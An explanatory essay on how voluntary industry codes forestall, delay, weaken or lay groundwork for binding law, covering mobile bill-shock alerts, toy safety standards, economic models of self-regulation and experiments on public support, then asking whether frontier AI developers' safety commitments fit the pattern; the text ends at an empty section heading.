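# Voluntary industry self-regulation as a substitute for binding law, and whether AI safety commitments fit the pattern

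## What it means for an industry to regulate itself in place of the law

An industry regulates itself when its firms write, monitor and enforce the rules that bind them. Film studios rate their own films, toy makers have set safety standards for toys, and advertisers run bodies that hear complaints about advertisements. Firms do this partly because a good reputation sells products and a common standard keeps careful firms from losing business to careless ones. But much self-regulation begins when a government is preparing a rule and firms hope to make it unnecessary. Sometimes they succeed, and sometimes the government turns the industry's own rules into law.

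Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have made public safety commitments since 2023. These commitments raise the same question of how such promises affect the chances of a law being passed.

### An everyday case: alerts for mobile phone bills

In October 2010 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, proposed a rule against "bill shock", the very large charge a customer gets after exceeding a monthly limit without noticing. The FCC's proposal, *Empowering Consumers to Avoid Bill Shock* (2010), would have required mobile carriers to send usage alerts. Senator Tom Udall of New Mexico also had a bill in Congress that called for similar alerts.

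A year later, with the rule still pending, the carriers' trade association, CTIA, announced its own guidelines. According to Next TV's *FCC Puts Bill Shock Proposal on Hold*, carriers would alert customers who reached their voice, data or text limits, send similar alerts about roaming abroad, and clearly disclose any tools they offered for tracking usage. The alerts would be free and automatic, and all would be running by 17 April 2013. The FCC put its order on hold but kept the proceeding open. Its chairman, Julius Genachowski, told PBS NewsHour that the agency had entered the talks with baselines the industry had to meet to avoid a rule, and that the FCC would act if carriers did not comply.

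Free Press' *Consumers Need Real Protection from Bill Shock* (2011), a statement from an advocacy group, objected that the carriers' commitment was not a rule and that the FCC could not enforce it. To monitor the carriers instead, the FCC (2012) opened a public website with a table of each one's progress, although CTIA supplied the information. When the deadline arrived, the agency announced that the participating carriers had met it and that about 97 percent of US wireless customers now had the alerts, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Marks Milestone in Effort to Eliminate 'Bill Shock'* (2013).

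### Voluntary codes, co-regulation and legislative threat

CTIA's guidelines were a voluntary code, a written set of rules that firms adopt, alone or as an industry, without any legal duty to do so. Self-regulation is the wider activity around the code, including checking whether firms follow it and dealing with those that do not. Many codes come with very little of that activity.

Governments usually play some part in self-regulation. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study of 23 schemes, places self-regulation and government regulation at two ends of a continuum, with co-regulation in between. In co-regulation, a statute sets the duty and a code, often written with industry, sets out how to meet it. The OECD's earlier *Regulatory Alternatives* says that legislation usually refers to the code or endorses it, while industry or professional bodies, rather than the government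 directly, punish firms that break it. The phone alerts fell short of co-regulation because no statute or rule obliged a carrier to send one, although the FCC had bargained over their content, including whether customers would have to opt in.

The carriers acted because their trade association faced a drafted rule, an agency ready to adopt it and a parallel bill in the Senate. Legislative threat is the likelihood, as firms see it, that a binding rule will pass if they do nothing. Firms can misjudge that likelihood, fearing a bill with no real chance or being unprepared for one that is likely to pass. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) opens with a technical director at the Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers describing the resulting strategy: "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government."

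A government can also write the threat into a statute. Danish law lets ministers make a voluntary agreement enforceable and extend it to firms that never joined. Ministers rarely use the power, but the OECD reports a belief that the power has made firms take their agreements much more seriously. Congress did something similar in 1990 with automatic garage door openers, which can trap a person under a closing door. The law, which is still in the U.S. Code, made an existing private safety standard binding and gave Underwriters Laboratories, which writes the standard, until June 1992 to require a further protective feature. If it did not, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for the safety of household goods, had to write the requirement itself by the end of October.

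Codes also differ in breadth (the share of an industry that joins) and depth (how far the code goes beyond existing law), and a code can easily have a lot of one and hardly any of the other. Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford, illustrates this with plastic food packaging (2019). A pledge to use 70 percent recycled content is deeper than one to use 30 percent, and a pledge by every company is broader than one by half of them.

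### Two meanings of "preempt"

The verb "preempt", common in writing on this subject, has two unrelated meanings. Economists and political scientists use it for what the phone carriers were trying to do. Maxwell and colleagues write of self-regulation that preempts political action, and Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ask, *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* To an American lawyer, preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Under the preemption clause in the garage door statute, the federal standard overrides state labelling rules and any state safety rules that are less protective, but other state rules remain in force.

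In AI policy, both meanings of "preempt" can apply to the same company, which may adopt a code in the hope of avoiding a state law and also lobby for a federal law that would override it. Separate terms are therefore clearer. To forestall a law is to stop, delay or weaken it politically. Federal preemption is the legal displacement of US state law by federal law. Forestalling has no legal force, so a legislature that drops a bill because of a code can take it up again, but a state cannot revive a preempted law on its own.

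### Four fates of a threatened law

Once a code exists, the law that prompted it may never pass, or it may pass late or in a weaker form than it otherwise would have. Lawmakers may also base the law on the code, turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty, which is called codification.

It is hard to tell when a proposed law has been defeated, because a law that never passes has no date of failure. The FCC put its phone rule on hold without setting an end date. Michael Copps, one of its commissioners, was pleased that a future commission could still adopt the rule. In April 2013 carriers were still sending the alerts voluntarily, and an observer could have called the rule either delayed or dead.

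Delaying a law can be a deliberate and respectable choice. The Netherlands has made extensive use of covenants, which are negotiated agreements between government and industry, mostly on the environment. Dutch governments used some of them as a stopgap until legislation passed, others to reach higher standards than the legislation required, and others instead of legislation. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model regulators, firms and activists, and find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. During the delay, the harm that the law would have prevented continues, except to the extent that the industry's code prevents it.

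A voluntary code may also weaken a bill by covering its most urgent part. Juul, the maker of nicotine vaping devices, restricted shop sales of the sweet and fruity flavours that attract teenagers. Malhotra interprets this as an attempt to avoid a broader restriction, such as a ban on every flavour, including mint and menthol. Overall protection can still increase when the law is weaker. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, voluntary pollution cuts reduce the cuts that the government later imposes, but by less than one for one, so total cuts increase.

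Toys are the clearest case of codification. The toy industry's association wrote a safety standard in 1976, which a general standards body later took over as ASTM F963. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 then made it mandatory, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's guidance on toys. The act also required the commission to review the voluntary standards for cots, high chairs and other durable products for small children, and to issue binding standards that were substantially the same or stricter.

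Cases in which a law is defeated, delayed or weakened after firms offer a voluntary code support the view that codes substitute for law, because the public gets less legislation or gets it later. When a code is eventually written into law, that supports the view that codes lay the groundwork for legislation. On this view, a few years of voluntary practice give lawmakers a text they know is workable, and firms that already bear the cost of compliance have less reason to fight a legal duty to comply. They may even welcome one, because it also binds the competitors who stayed out.

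The two views are harder to separate than this suggests. A legislature that copies a shallow code into law may dilute the law it would otherwise have passed. The drafters of the infant products provision guarded against this by allowing the agency to go further than industry had gone. A single code can also change roles over time. The toy standard was voluntary for thirty-two years, and from 1981 a general provision of US law required the CPSC to rely on adequate voluntary standards instead of writing its own. For much of that period, a decent industry standard was therefore a legal reason not to have a federal rule. The toy standard then became the federal rule, so someone studying it could fairly have called it a substitute for law in 1995 and groundwork for law in 2010.

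### What would make a code a good substitute

Forestalling a law is not bad in itself. An industry code is a good substitute when it achieves at least what the law would have, at lower cost.

The comparison is with the law that would really have passed, after the lobbying and the amendments, and with the way officials would really have enforced it. It is unfair to a code to measure it against an ideal statute, and far too kind to measure it against nothing. What would have happened to the law had there been no code is the counterfactual, and nobody observes it directly. On the other side of the comparison stands what firms do, which may differ a good deal from what they signed. The OECD study gives a British example. Payday lenders, who make small short-term loans, adopted industry standards in 2012. A government survey of customers the next year found that the lenders did not fully abide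 by them. (The same study warns that its cases do not cover areas where self-regulation has been ineffective, so its long list of benefits describes what codes can do and says little about how often they do it.)

US product safety law contains a version of the test. The CPSC must rely on a voluntary standard whenever compliance with it would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk of injury and substantial compliance is likely. This version is somewhat easier to pass, because a standard can be adequate and still do less than a federal rule would have done. It also depends on someone checking whether companies comply. A 1990 amendment required the CPSC to devise ways of monitoring compliance with the standards it relies on, but the GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in a later review that nobody routinely tracked compliance with voluntary standards, though people in the industry generally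 believed it was high.

The phone alerts come fairly close to passing. The code adopted the three main proposals in the FCC's draft and covered 97 percent of customers. The alerts were running thirty months after the agency first proposed a rule, and it isn't clear that a rule would have taken effect sooner. But nobody had promised alerts to the other 3 percent of customers, and a carrier could have quietly dropped the alerts in later years without breaking any rule.

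How to count costs is more contentious. They include what firms spend on compliance and what the state spends on enforcement, but they can also include spending on the political fight over the law, as they do in Maxwell and colleagues' model. In that model, the contest between firms and consumers produces weaker pollution rules than would be best for society, and a code that avoids the contest may leave pollution control even further from the best level. Yet under the conditions they set out, firms and consumers both end up better off than if they had fought, because neither side pays for lobbying. Such a code fails the stricter test whenever it controls less pollution than the law would have. The stricter test seems right where the people exposed to the harm are not those who would have paid for the campaign, since they don't benefit from the money saved on lobbying. *Regulation, Public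 Attitudes, and Private Governance* cautions that even where a code brings real benefits, they may be smaller than those of regulation, and they depend on the firms' sincerity.

A voluntary code can forestall a law without being a good replacement for it. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, relatively modest environmental programmes were enough to dissuade voters, activists and officials from asking for stricter rules.

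### The question for AI

In AI, the firms at issue are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Some of their commitments are joint pledges to governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recounts that a group of them made pledges to the White House in July 2023, and that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Other commitments are safety frameworks, documents in which a developer publishes how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them.

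A sceptic will notice that AI safety commitments lack many features of self-regulation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of current AI governance, observes that the developers decide what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results. Outsiders have to rely on the companies' reports. Developers can revise a commitment unilaterally, and when one lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. If that description is right, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the commitments are a good substitute for law, but the commitments might still forestall one.

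There is, however, a theoretical case for voluntary commitments. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race between developers and finds that punishing all risk-taking can leave society worse off. Letting developers choose whether to commit, and punishing those who break their commitments, gives good results in every version of the short race that the model covers. But this result depends on other developers or an institution punishing violations, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds no accountability in the existing commitments beyond self-reporting. The model also doesn't describe pledges that developers can rewrite at will.

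A statute could supply the missing penalty, but there is disagreement about whether AI developers' commitments prepare the way for legislation or weaken the case for it. Safety frameworks might do for AI law what the 1976 standard did for toy law, providing a tested text that a legislature can make binding. They might equally give a legislature a reason not to act, because the companies appear to be handling the problem already.

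## Why firms restrain themselves when a law threatens

A firm that adopts a voluntary code to avoid a law accepts a cost now because the law might cost more, even though the law might never pass. Economists have modelled this choice formally, mostly for pollution. In their models, who gains from a code depends largely on who decides whether it is good enough and whether firms can go back on it.

### Keeping the public out of politics

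Maxwell and colleagues adapt models of how an established company keeps a rival out of its market. In their version, the potential entrant is the public, which may enter politics. The game has three stages. First, firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, which may be none. Second, consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to organize. If they do, both sides spend money on lobbying, and the compulsory cuts that follow depend on how much each side spends. Third, the firms produce and sell their goods, bearing the cost of both the voluntary and the compulsory cuts.

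The public bears a fixed cost to organize, separate from the cost of lobbying, because people have to find out what the pollution does to them and which remedies would work, and then agree on a common position. Firms have similar tasks, but the model sets their organizing cost at zero because there are few of them and each can easily work out what a rule would cost it. Firms can therefore prevent a campaign for a stricter law by voluntarily cutting enough pollution that the campaign would no longer be worth its cost to the public.

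Voluntary pollution cuts can deter consumers from lobbying for a law, much as an established company deters a rival from entering its market. A rival that stays out normally earns the same whatever the company does, so the company has to make entry less attractive. Consumers get cleaner air whether or not they organize, so voluntary cuts make not organizing more attractive. The cuts also improve what consumers would have after a political fight, but by less, because firms have already conceded part of what consumers could win. Consumers would also spend less on that fight, because they gain less from each further cut, while firms would spend more, because each further cut is more expensive than the last.

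### A worked example

In an invented example with simpler politics, a law passes with probability 0.5 if the public fights for it, and it imposes a strictness of 6. Each unit of strictness is worth one unit to the public. Complying costs firms half the square of the strictness, so the law would cost them 18. Organizing to fight for the law costs the public F. The public's benefits and the firms' costs are on separate scales, so they cannot be meaningfully added.

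Without a code, firms lose 9 on average from a fight, and the public gains 3 − F. Suppose firms adopt a code of strictness s. If the public doesn't fight, it gets s. If it fights, it gets 6 half the time and s the other half, and loses F either way, so fighting is worth 3 + s/2 − F. Each extra unit of strictness adds 1 to the value of not fighting but only 0.5 to the value of fighting, so the public has no reason to fight once the code reaches 6 − 2F.

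| Cost of organizing (F) | Code that keeps the public at home | Cost of that code to firms | What happens | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.5 | about 15 | No code; the public fights | 2.75 on average |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | A code of 4; no fight | 4, instead of 2 from a fight |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | A code of 2; no fight | 2, instead of 1 from a fight |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | No code; no fight | 0 |

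When F is 1, both sides gain from a code. Firms pay 8 for it instead of an expected 9 for the fight, and the public gets 4 instead of 2. When F is 0.25, a fight costs the public so little that only a very strict code would prevent it. That code would cost firms about 15, so they prefer to fight. When F is 3, a fight would bring the public nothing after costs, so firms face no law even if they do nothing. Firms adopt codes only when F is between about 0.88, where the necessary code costs them exactly 9, and 3.

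Maxwell and colleagues prove that this pattern holds more generally, and they use data on toxic chemical releases to test its main prediction, that a stronger threat leads to more restraint. Within the range of organizing costs where codes appear, the code gets weaker as the cost rises. In some versions of the model, this range begins at zero, because lobbying alone can cost so much that the public will accept a code even when organizing is free.

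A weaker code can leave the public better off even though the air is dirtier. When F is 2, the code has a strictness of 2, while a fight would have produced an average of 3. The public saves the cost of the campaign, which more than makes up for the dirtier air.

Lowering the public's cost of organizing can also hurt the public. In the table, the public gets 4 when F is 1 but only 2.75 when F is 0.25, because firms no longer offer a code at the lower cost. Maxwell and colleagues therefore caution against assuming that governments should subsidize consumer groups, as some American states do by funding offices that represent customers when utilities ask for higher prices. But a subsidy can help where organizing was so expensive that firms offered no code. For example, lowering F from 3 to 1 raises what the public gets from 0 to 4.

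Segerson (2018) notes in a review of this literature that some scholars think voluntary approaches work best under a strong regulatory threat. In the example, whether this is true depends on what makes the threat strong. Codes eventually disappear if organizing gets cheaper, but not if the law becomes more likely to pass. If the law is certain to pass once the public fights for it, firms offer a code even when F is 0.25, because the necessary code of 5.75 costs them about 16.5 and the law would cost them 18.

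In the full model, firms and the public both gain only if one side's lobbying spending does little to change how effective the other side's spending is. Otherwise, a code could weaken the public's position in a lobbying fight so badly that the public would give up and end up worse off than if firms had offered nothing. When the condition holds, a code leads to more total pollution control if a fight does follow. If the public could lobby from this stronger position and still prefers not to, it must have gained from the code.

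### Firms that leave the code to others

The example treats an industry as a single firm. In practice, each firm would rather let the others make the cuts that a code requires. Suppose all the firms agree on a code strict enough to keep the public from organizing, and one of them drops out. The public may then organize, but the law that follows will be milder because of the other firms' cuts, and the firm that dropped out benefits without having contributed. Firms acting separately can therefore sustain only weaker codes, in which each firm knows that its own contribution decides whether the public organizes. They prevent laws over a narrower range of organizing costs than firms that act together.

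This gives trade associations an obvious role. It also leads Maxwell and colleagues to argue that antitrust law should let competitors coordinate on pollution cuts, although it rightly stops them from coordinating on prices. Their model gives no general prediction about whether codes are rarer in industries with many firms. Free-riding is worse in those industries, but the number of firms also affects how strict the law would be, and so how strict the code has to be. An earlier study that Maxwell and colleagues cite, by Arora and Cason (1995), found that firms were more likely to cut pollution voluntarily in industries not dominated by a few large companies.

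A code can also survive when only some firms in an industry follow it. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, model firms that face a tax on emissions unless the whole industry meets a target. They find that some firms have a reason to take part even though others free-ride, because covering the free-riders' share of the target is still better for them than paying the tax.

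### Why the promise has to bind

All the gains so far assume that firms cannot withdraw the code. Maxwell and colleagues suggest several ways a firm could commit itself. It could build cleaner technology into its plant. A timber company could sell an environmental group the right to dictate how it cuts trees. A firm could also advertise its restraint so heavily that it could never credibly retreat. They acknowledge in a note that voluntary cuts have no strategic effect unless they are binding.

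In the example with F at 1, suppose that firms promise 4 but deliver 1. Because the public believes the promise, it does not organize and gets 1, when a fight would have been worth 2. Firms pay 0.5 instead of 8. Had the public foreseen this outcome, it would have organized straight away, so a code that firms do not intend to keep can forestall a law only while people overestimate it. The assumption that firms keep their promises therefore matters more than any other when applying the model to a real code, since most codes are easier to abandon than a factory's equipment.

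### Bargaining with a regulator

In this model, firms act and the public then accepts the result or fights it, without any negotiation. But many real codes, such as the one for mobile phone alerts, come out of talks between firms and officials. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models such talks. A regulator and a firm bargain over how much pollution the firm will cut, both knowing that if they fail to agree, there is a fixed probability that a legislature will impose a law. The firm will accept any agreement that costs it less than it expects the law to cost, and the regulator will accept any that does at least as well as it expects the law to do. Their relative bargaining power determines where the agreement falls between these two limits.

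As the example shows, there is usually room for a deal. The firm expects the law to cost it 9, so it would accept a voluntary strictness of up to about 4.2, which costs the same. A regulator who cared only about strictness would accept anything above 3, the average of 6 and 0. These ranges overlap because the firm's costs rise steeply with strictness. A certain strictness of 3 costs it 4.5, while an even chance of 6 or 0 costs it 9 on average, so it will accept more than 3 to avoid the gamble. If the law's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the range of possible deals moves up to between 4.8 and about 5.4.

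In a companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) reach the same conclusion in general terms, that firms usually agree to larger pollution cuts when a law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the agreed cuts can reach the level that is best for society, but this is not guaranteed. When several firms are involved, free-riding makes any agreement less likely.

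Most agreements of this kind are not enforceable in court. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, asks what would make a firm keep one anyway. In his model the regulator has a single punishment for a broken promise, which is to go to the legislature after all, and that takes time. The firm keeps its promise only if

C(B) ≤ δ[C(L) + x(L)].

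Here B is the pollution cut in the agreement, L is the cut that the law would require, and C is the cost of making each. The term x(L) is what the firm would pay in campaign contributions to get the law down to L. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm gives to later costs. In the worked example, leaving campaign contributions aside, keeping a code of 4 costs 8 now and breaking it costs an expected 9 later, so the firm keeps the code only if δ is at least 8/9, or about 0.89. A less patient firm does better by signing, doing nothing and waiting for the law. Glachant calls this a delaying strategy, and the firm may have planned from the start to break the agreement.

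An agreement also saves a firm the contributions it would make to lobby the legislature, so a firm that is sure to keep its word may accept a target stricter than the law it expects. But a legislature that is easy to lobby passes weak laws. This makes an agreement look better by comparison, but it also weakens the punishment for breaking one, because that punishment is the law itself.

*Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models a green lobby and a polluters' lobby competing for influence, and finds that an agreement that improves welfare always emerges. The later published article, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (Glachant, 2007), makes a narrower case for voluntary agreements. It finds that unenforceable agreements can still do better than legislation when lobbying Congress is very effective and neither the polluter nor the regulator heavily discounts the future.

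### When someone else accepts the code

The public does well in Maxwell and colleagues' model partly because it decides for itself whether a code is good enough, whereas usually an official decides on its behalf. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, warns that agreements can raise firms' compliance costs and still make society worse off. Glachant explains how this can happen in a 1999 version of Hansen's model, where the regulator is politically biased but the legislature that might pass the law wants what is best for society. The regulator and the polluter may then find a deal that suits them both and keeps the legislature out. Glachant also describes a model by Manzini and Mariotti (2003), in which a regulator who dislikes going to the legislature bargains with several firms, and the firm with the most aggressive attitude to environmental control largely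 determines the result.

Activists can also put pressure on a firm without help from the state. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad treat a boycott as a war of attrition, in which each side bears losses while it waits for the other to give in. In their model, if no regulator is active, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott. In that case, the possibility of a boycott helps activists and hurts firms.

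This reverses when there is an active regulator. Firms then restrain themselves to keep the regulator away, and the option of settling privately helps firms and hurts activists. This is probably because the regulator saves administrative costs by leaving a restrained firm alone, even where activists would have preferred a rule. In the 2015 version of *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a boycott makes self-regulation more likely without a regulator and public regulation more likely with one. Egorov and Harstad consider their results consistent with the United States relying more on activism and self-regulation, and Europe more on public regulation.

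A firm can also weaken a regulator's bargaining position by acting first. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, Fleckinger and Glachant (2011) model a firm that commits to better behaviour before the regulator responds. This early move improves welfare if the regulator can only impose a rule, but reduces it if the regulator chooses to negotiate an agreement instead. One plausible explanation is that the firm has already taken the easy steps, so a law would achieve less and is a less convincing threat in the talks. If so, officials who plan to negotiate have reason to be wary of a code adopted just before talks begin.

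### Codes that invite or shape a law

In most of these models, a firm never wants the law. Maxwell and colleagues point out that this follows from their assumption that all firms are identical and no new ones can enter, so no firm can profit from a strict rule that raises its rivals' costs. Real firms differ, and a firm that can comply cheaply may want a law that its competitors will struggle to meet.

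Denicolò (2008), in *A Signaling Model of Environmental Overcompliance*, shows how a firm that would benefit from a stricter law might use voluntary restraint to get one. The government does not know how expensive compliance is, and would set a strict rule if it knew the cost was low. A firm that goes well beyond current law provides evidence that the cost is low, because firms with high costs would find it too expensive to do the same. The government then tightens the rule for everyone, and the firm gains if the new rule costs its rivals more than it costs the firm. Someone who saw only a code followed by a law might conclude that the code had failed to prevent the law, when the firm had adopted the code to bring the law about.

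The same evidence can count against the firm that provides it. In *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, Lyon and Maxwell (2016) consider regulators who have some freedom over what they ask of firms. A company that cleans up early reveals that it can do so at a reasonable cost, and a regulator may later demand more of it than of a dirtier company. Knowing this, the company may hold back. The two models differ because a stricter rule for the whole industry can give the cleaner firm an advantage, while a stricter demand on that firm alone only adds to its costs.

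Firms have less reason to hold back from voluntary action if they trust the government not to change its demands. In *Regulatory Commitment to Negotiated Agreements*, Delmas and Terlaak (2002) compare agreements in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, and stress how much a change can cost a firm that has already altered its technology or management to meet a target. Firms that expect such changes are unlikely to act voluntarily. But Delmas and Terlaak argue, against earlier research, that regulators need discretion to make credible commitments, because most of these agreements are informal deals with little parliamentary oversight, and an official without discretion could not conclude one. Lyon and Maxwell's model suggests a drawback to this discretion, since an official who can make a deal may also be able to ask for more later.

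A firm can also act early to make the eventual law weaker. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality Leadership When Regulatory Standards Are Forthcoming*, study two firms whose products differ in quality, which could mean cleanliness or safety, when the government plans a minimum standard. Ordinarily, a strict minimum forces the lower-quality firm to improve, and the higher-quality firm then improves too so that its product still stands out. But if the higher-quality firm has already committed itself to a modest level of quality, it will not improve in response. The government then gains less from a strict minimum and sets a weaker one.

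Investment can have a similar effect even when nobody plans it. Maxwell and colleagues suggest extending their model to equipment that can reduce pollution only up to a certain limit. Once firms have installed such equipment, a standard above the limit would force them to scrap it. That makes the stricter law much more expensive for them and gives them more reason to forestall it. A code that firms carry out faithfully can therefore make a stricter law harder to pass.

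### Safety commitments in a race to build AI

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, by Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira, examines whether voluntary commitments could do better than a rule that punishes every risk. Its model has no legislature that a voluntary code might forestall. Two developers race for a large prize, and each takes safety precautions at every step or at none. Precautions take money and time, so a developer that skips them works s times as fast. The first to finish wins the prize, and the two share it if they finish together. But a developer that skipped the precautions loses everything with probability p, the risk of a disaster.

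If the prize is much larger than any other gain or cost, the others can be ignored. Two reckless developers earn the prize at s times the rate of two careful ones, but they keep it only with probability 1 − p. They therefore do better than two careful ones when s(1 − p) is more than 1, which means when p is below 1 − 1/s. Developers still have an incentive to be reckless when p is somewhat higher, because a reckless developer that races a careful one takes the whole prize instead of half. That incentive disappears only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

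In Han and colleagues' main simulations, reckless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, which puts the two risk thresholds at about 33 percent and 78 percent. When the risk is between them, both developers would be better off if both were careful, but competition makes them reckless. Below 33 percent, recklessness gives the better outcome in the model, and a rule that punishes it does harm. To punish only the right developers, a regulator would have to know the true risk, which nobody knows early in a technology's life.

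Voluntary commitments avoid this problem. Before the race, the developers can agree to take precautions, and the agreement holds only if both accept it. A developer that breaks the agreement is slowed down as punishment, while one that never agreed faces no penalty. Han and colleagues simulate a population of developers who tend to copy whatever strategy is doing well. When the risk is low, developers that refuse to commit and skip the precautions come to dominate. At intermediate risk, developers that commit, keep their word and punish cheats prevail. They also skip precautions when they race someone who will not commit, so a rival gains nothing by refusing. Some cheats survive if punishing them takes a lot of resources and has little effect. The results are much the same when an outside institution does the punishing.

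The model's payoffs include only the developers, however, so in a disaster the reckless developer loses its winnings and nobody else is harmed. Recklessness at a 30 percent risk of disaster is therefore the better outcome only when judged by the developers' payoffs. If a disaster also hurt the public, the acceptable risk would be lower, perhaps much lower, and a developer's freedom to stay out of the agreement could be dangerous. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts between developers to enforce the punishment, which would let a court hold them to a promise that no statute had required.

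## How to tell whether a voluntary code stopped a law

In the economists' models, firms restrain themselves more when they face the threat of a law, and their restraint then prevents the law from passing. With good pollution data, anyone can check whether firms cut their pollution, but checking whether the cuts stopped a law is much harder because it requires knowing whether the law would have passed if the firms had done nothing.

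### Why counting bills rarely settles it

Most bills fail whatever the industry does. Committees never take them up, sessions end, or sponsors lose interest or leave office. So when a bill fails after an industry announces a code, the code may have had nothing to do with the failure, even if the trade association claims credit for stopping the bill and the bill's supporters blame the code.

One remedy would be to compare many bills, some of which faced a code and some of which did not. Suppose that 40 percent of bills pass without a code and 25 percent pass with one. This is a large effect, because codes would be stopping more than a third of the laws that would otherwise have passed. Yet a researcher would need about 150 comparable bills in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 20 bills in each group, the most likely result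 is about eight laws without a code and five with one, and the chance of detecting the effect falls to about one in six.

A code's effect is harder to detect when fewer bills pass. If 4 percent of bills pass without a code and 2.5 percent pass with one, the proportional effect is the same, but the researcher needs about 2,200 bills in each group to detect it. No industry has faced anything like that many similar bills.

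Even with enough bills, the comparison could mislead, because firms write codes where the threat of a law is strongest. In the invented example below, 100 bills are strong threats, with a 60 percent chance of passing if there is no code, and 100 are weak threats, with a 10 percent chance. A code cuts either chance by a quarter, and firms mostly write codes against the strong threats.

| Threat | Bills facing a code | Laws passed, on average | Bills facing no code | Laws passed, on average |
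|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 36 | 20 | 12 |
| Weak | 20 | 1.5 | 80 | 8 |
| All bills | 100 | 37.5 | 100 | 20 |

Every code in the example made a law less likely, but the bills that faced a code passed almost twice as often as the others. Comparing only bills that posed a strong threat would show the codes' true effect. But the comparison has to use the threat as firms perceive it, which outsiders can judge only from rough signs, such as how many sponsors a bill has.

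The bias can also run the other way and make codes look more effective than they are. If firms oppose the most popular bills outright and offer codes only against bills that a modest concession can defeat, the bills that face a code will fail often, partly because they were easy to defeat.

A count of bills also misses the codes that worked best at preventing laws. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, a successful code persuades the public not to organize at all, so nobody drafts a bill whose failure could be counted. A bill that passes in a much weaker form because of a code is counted like any other law.

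### Experiments on people who ask for laws

In an experiment, researchers decide who hears about a code, so the strength of the threat of a law cannot distort the comparison. Malhotra and colleagues ran such experiments on voters, activists and officials. The activists were affiliates of Audubon, an American bird conservation organization.

The experiments covered six environmental issues. The researchers first asked people how strongly they supported a strict government measure, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2019). They then described ways companies might regulate themselves and measured support again, on a 100-point scale. The voluntary programmes differed in breadth and depth.

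Among the Audubon affiliates, support for the government measure fell by 20 points when the programme was broad and deep. It fell by 14 points when the programme was broad but shallow, and by only 2 or 3 points when few companies joined. Support fell less among officials than among the activists, by 11 points for a broad and deep programme and 9 for a broad but shallow one.

Breadth therefore mattered much more than depth. Once the whole industry had joined, making the programme deeper lowered support by only another 6 points among activists and 2 among officials. An industry that wants to forestall a law while conceding as little as possible would do best to get every company to sign something modest. The threat of a law may not produce strict codes, because the people who could carry out the threat seem to ask for little in return for dropping it. The results also help explain why trade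 associations, which can bring in a whole industry, write so many codes.

These figures show a change in opinion, which falls short of defeating a bill. An activist whose support drops from 90 to 70 still wants the law and may still campaign for it. In the economic models, the outcome depends on whether people will take on the burden of a campaign, and answering a survey takes almost no effort. The government measures were also severe. People who stop supporting a ban once companies offer to use more recycled plastic might still support a milder rule.

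The scenarios were also simpler than politics. Respondents had only the researchers' description of a programme, with no rival group telling them that the companies would not keep to it. Some may have lowered their second answer because being asked again seemed to invite a change. But a real industry can advertise its code for years and send lobbyists to explain it to legislators, so the experiments could understate a code's effect as easily as exaggerate it.

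### When a company's example raises support for a law

Dana and Nadler's two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* suggest that when a company announces it has adopted a practice, such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs, public support for a law requiring that practice can increase. The effect depends on people's political orientation. People might take the company's action as a sign that the problem is serious enough to need a law, or they might conclude that companies are already dealing with it. Dana and Nadler propose that legislators use corporate endorsements when explaining an issue to the public.

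The number of companies involved may account for part of the difference. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, which describes the research project, gives the example of McDonald's giving up eggs from caged hens. A decision by one restaurant chain doesn't affect most hens. Malhotra and colleagues found that narrow programmes hardly reduced support for a law, so an announcement by one company could still increase it.

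The laws also differed, which probably matters more. Malhotra and colleagues asked about government measures stricter than what the companies offered, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring what a company had already done. When a company stops buying eggs from caged hens, it shows that a business can survive without them, which weakens the main argument against requiring every business to stop. But it doesn't show that a business could survive a much stricter rule, and it may make such a rule look unnecessary.

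People also differ in how much they can learn from a company. An Audubon affiliate presumably already knows that plastic waste is a problem. Someone who has never thought about hens may start because McDonald's has, and may trust the company more than a campaigner on what a change would cost.

If the difference between the laws is the main reason, the same code could lower support for a law that goes further than the code and raise support for a law that copies it. An experiment could test this by varying the breadth of the code and the strictness of the law separately, with the same people and the same issue.

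### What happened to toxic chemicals

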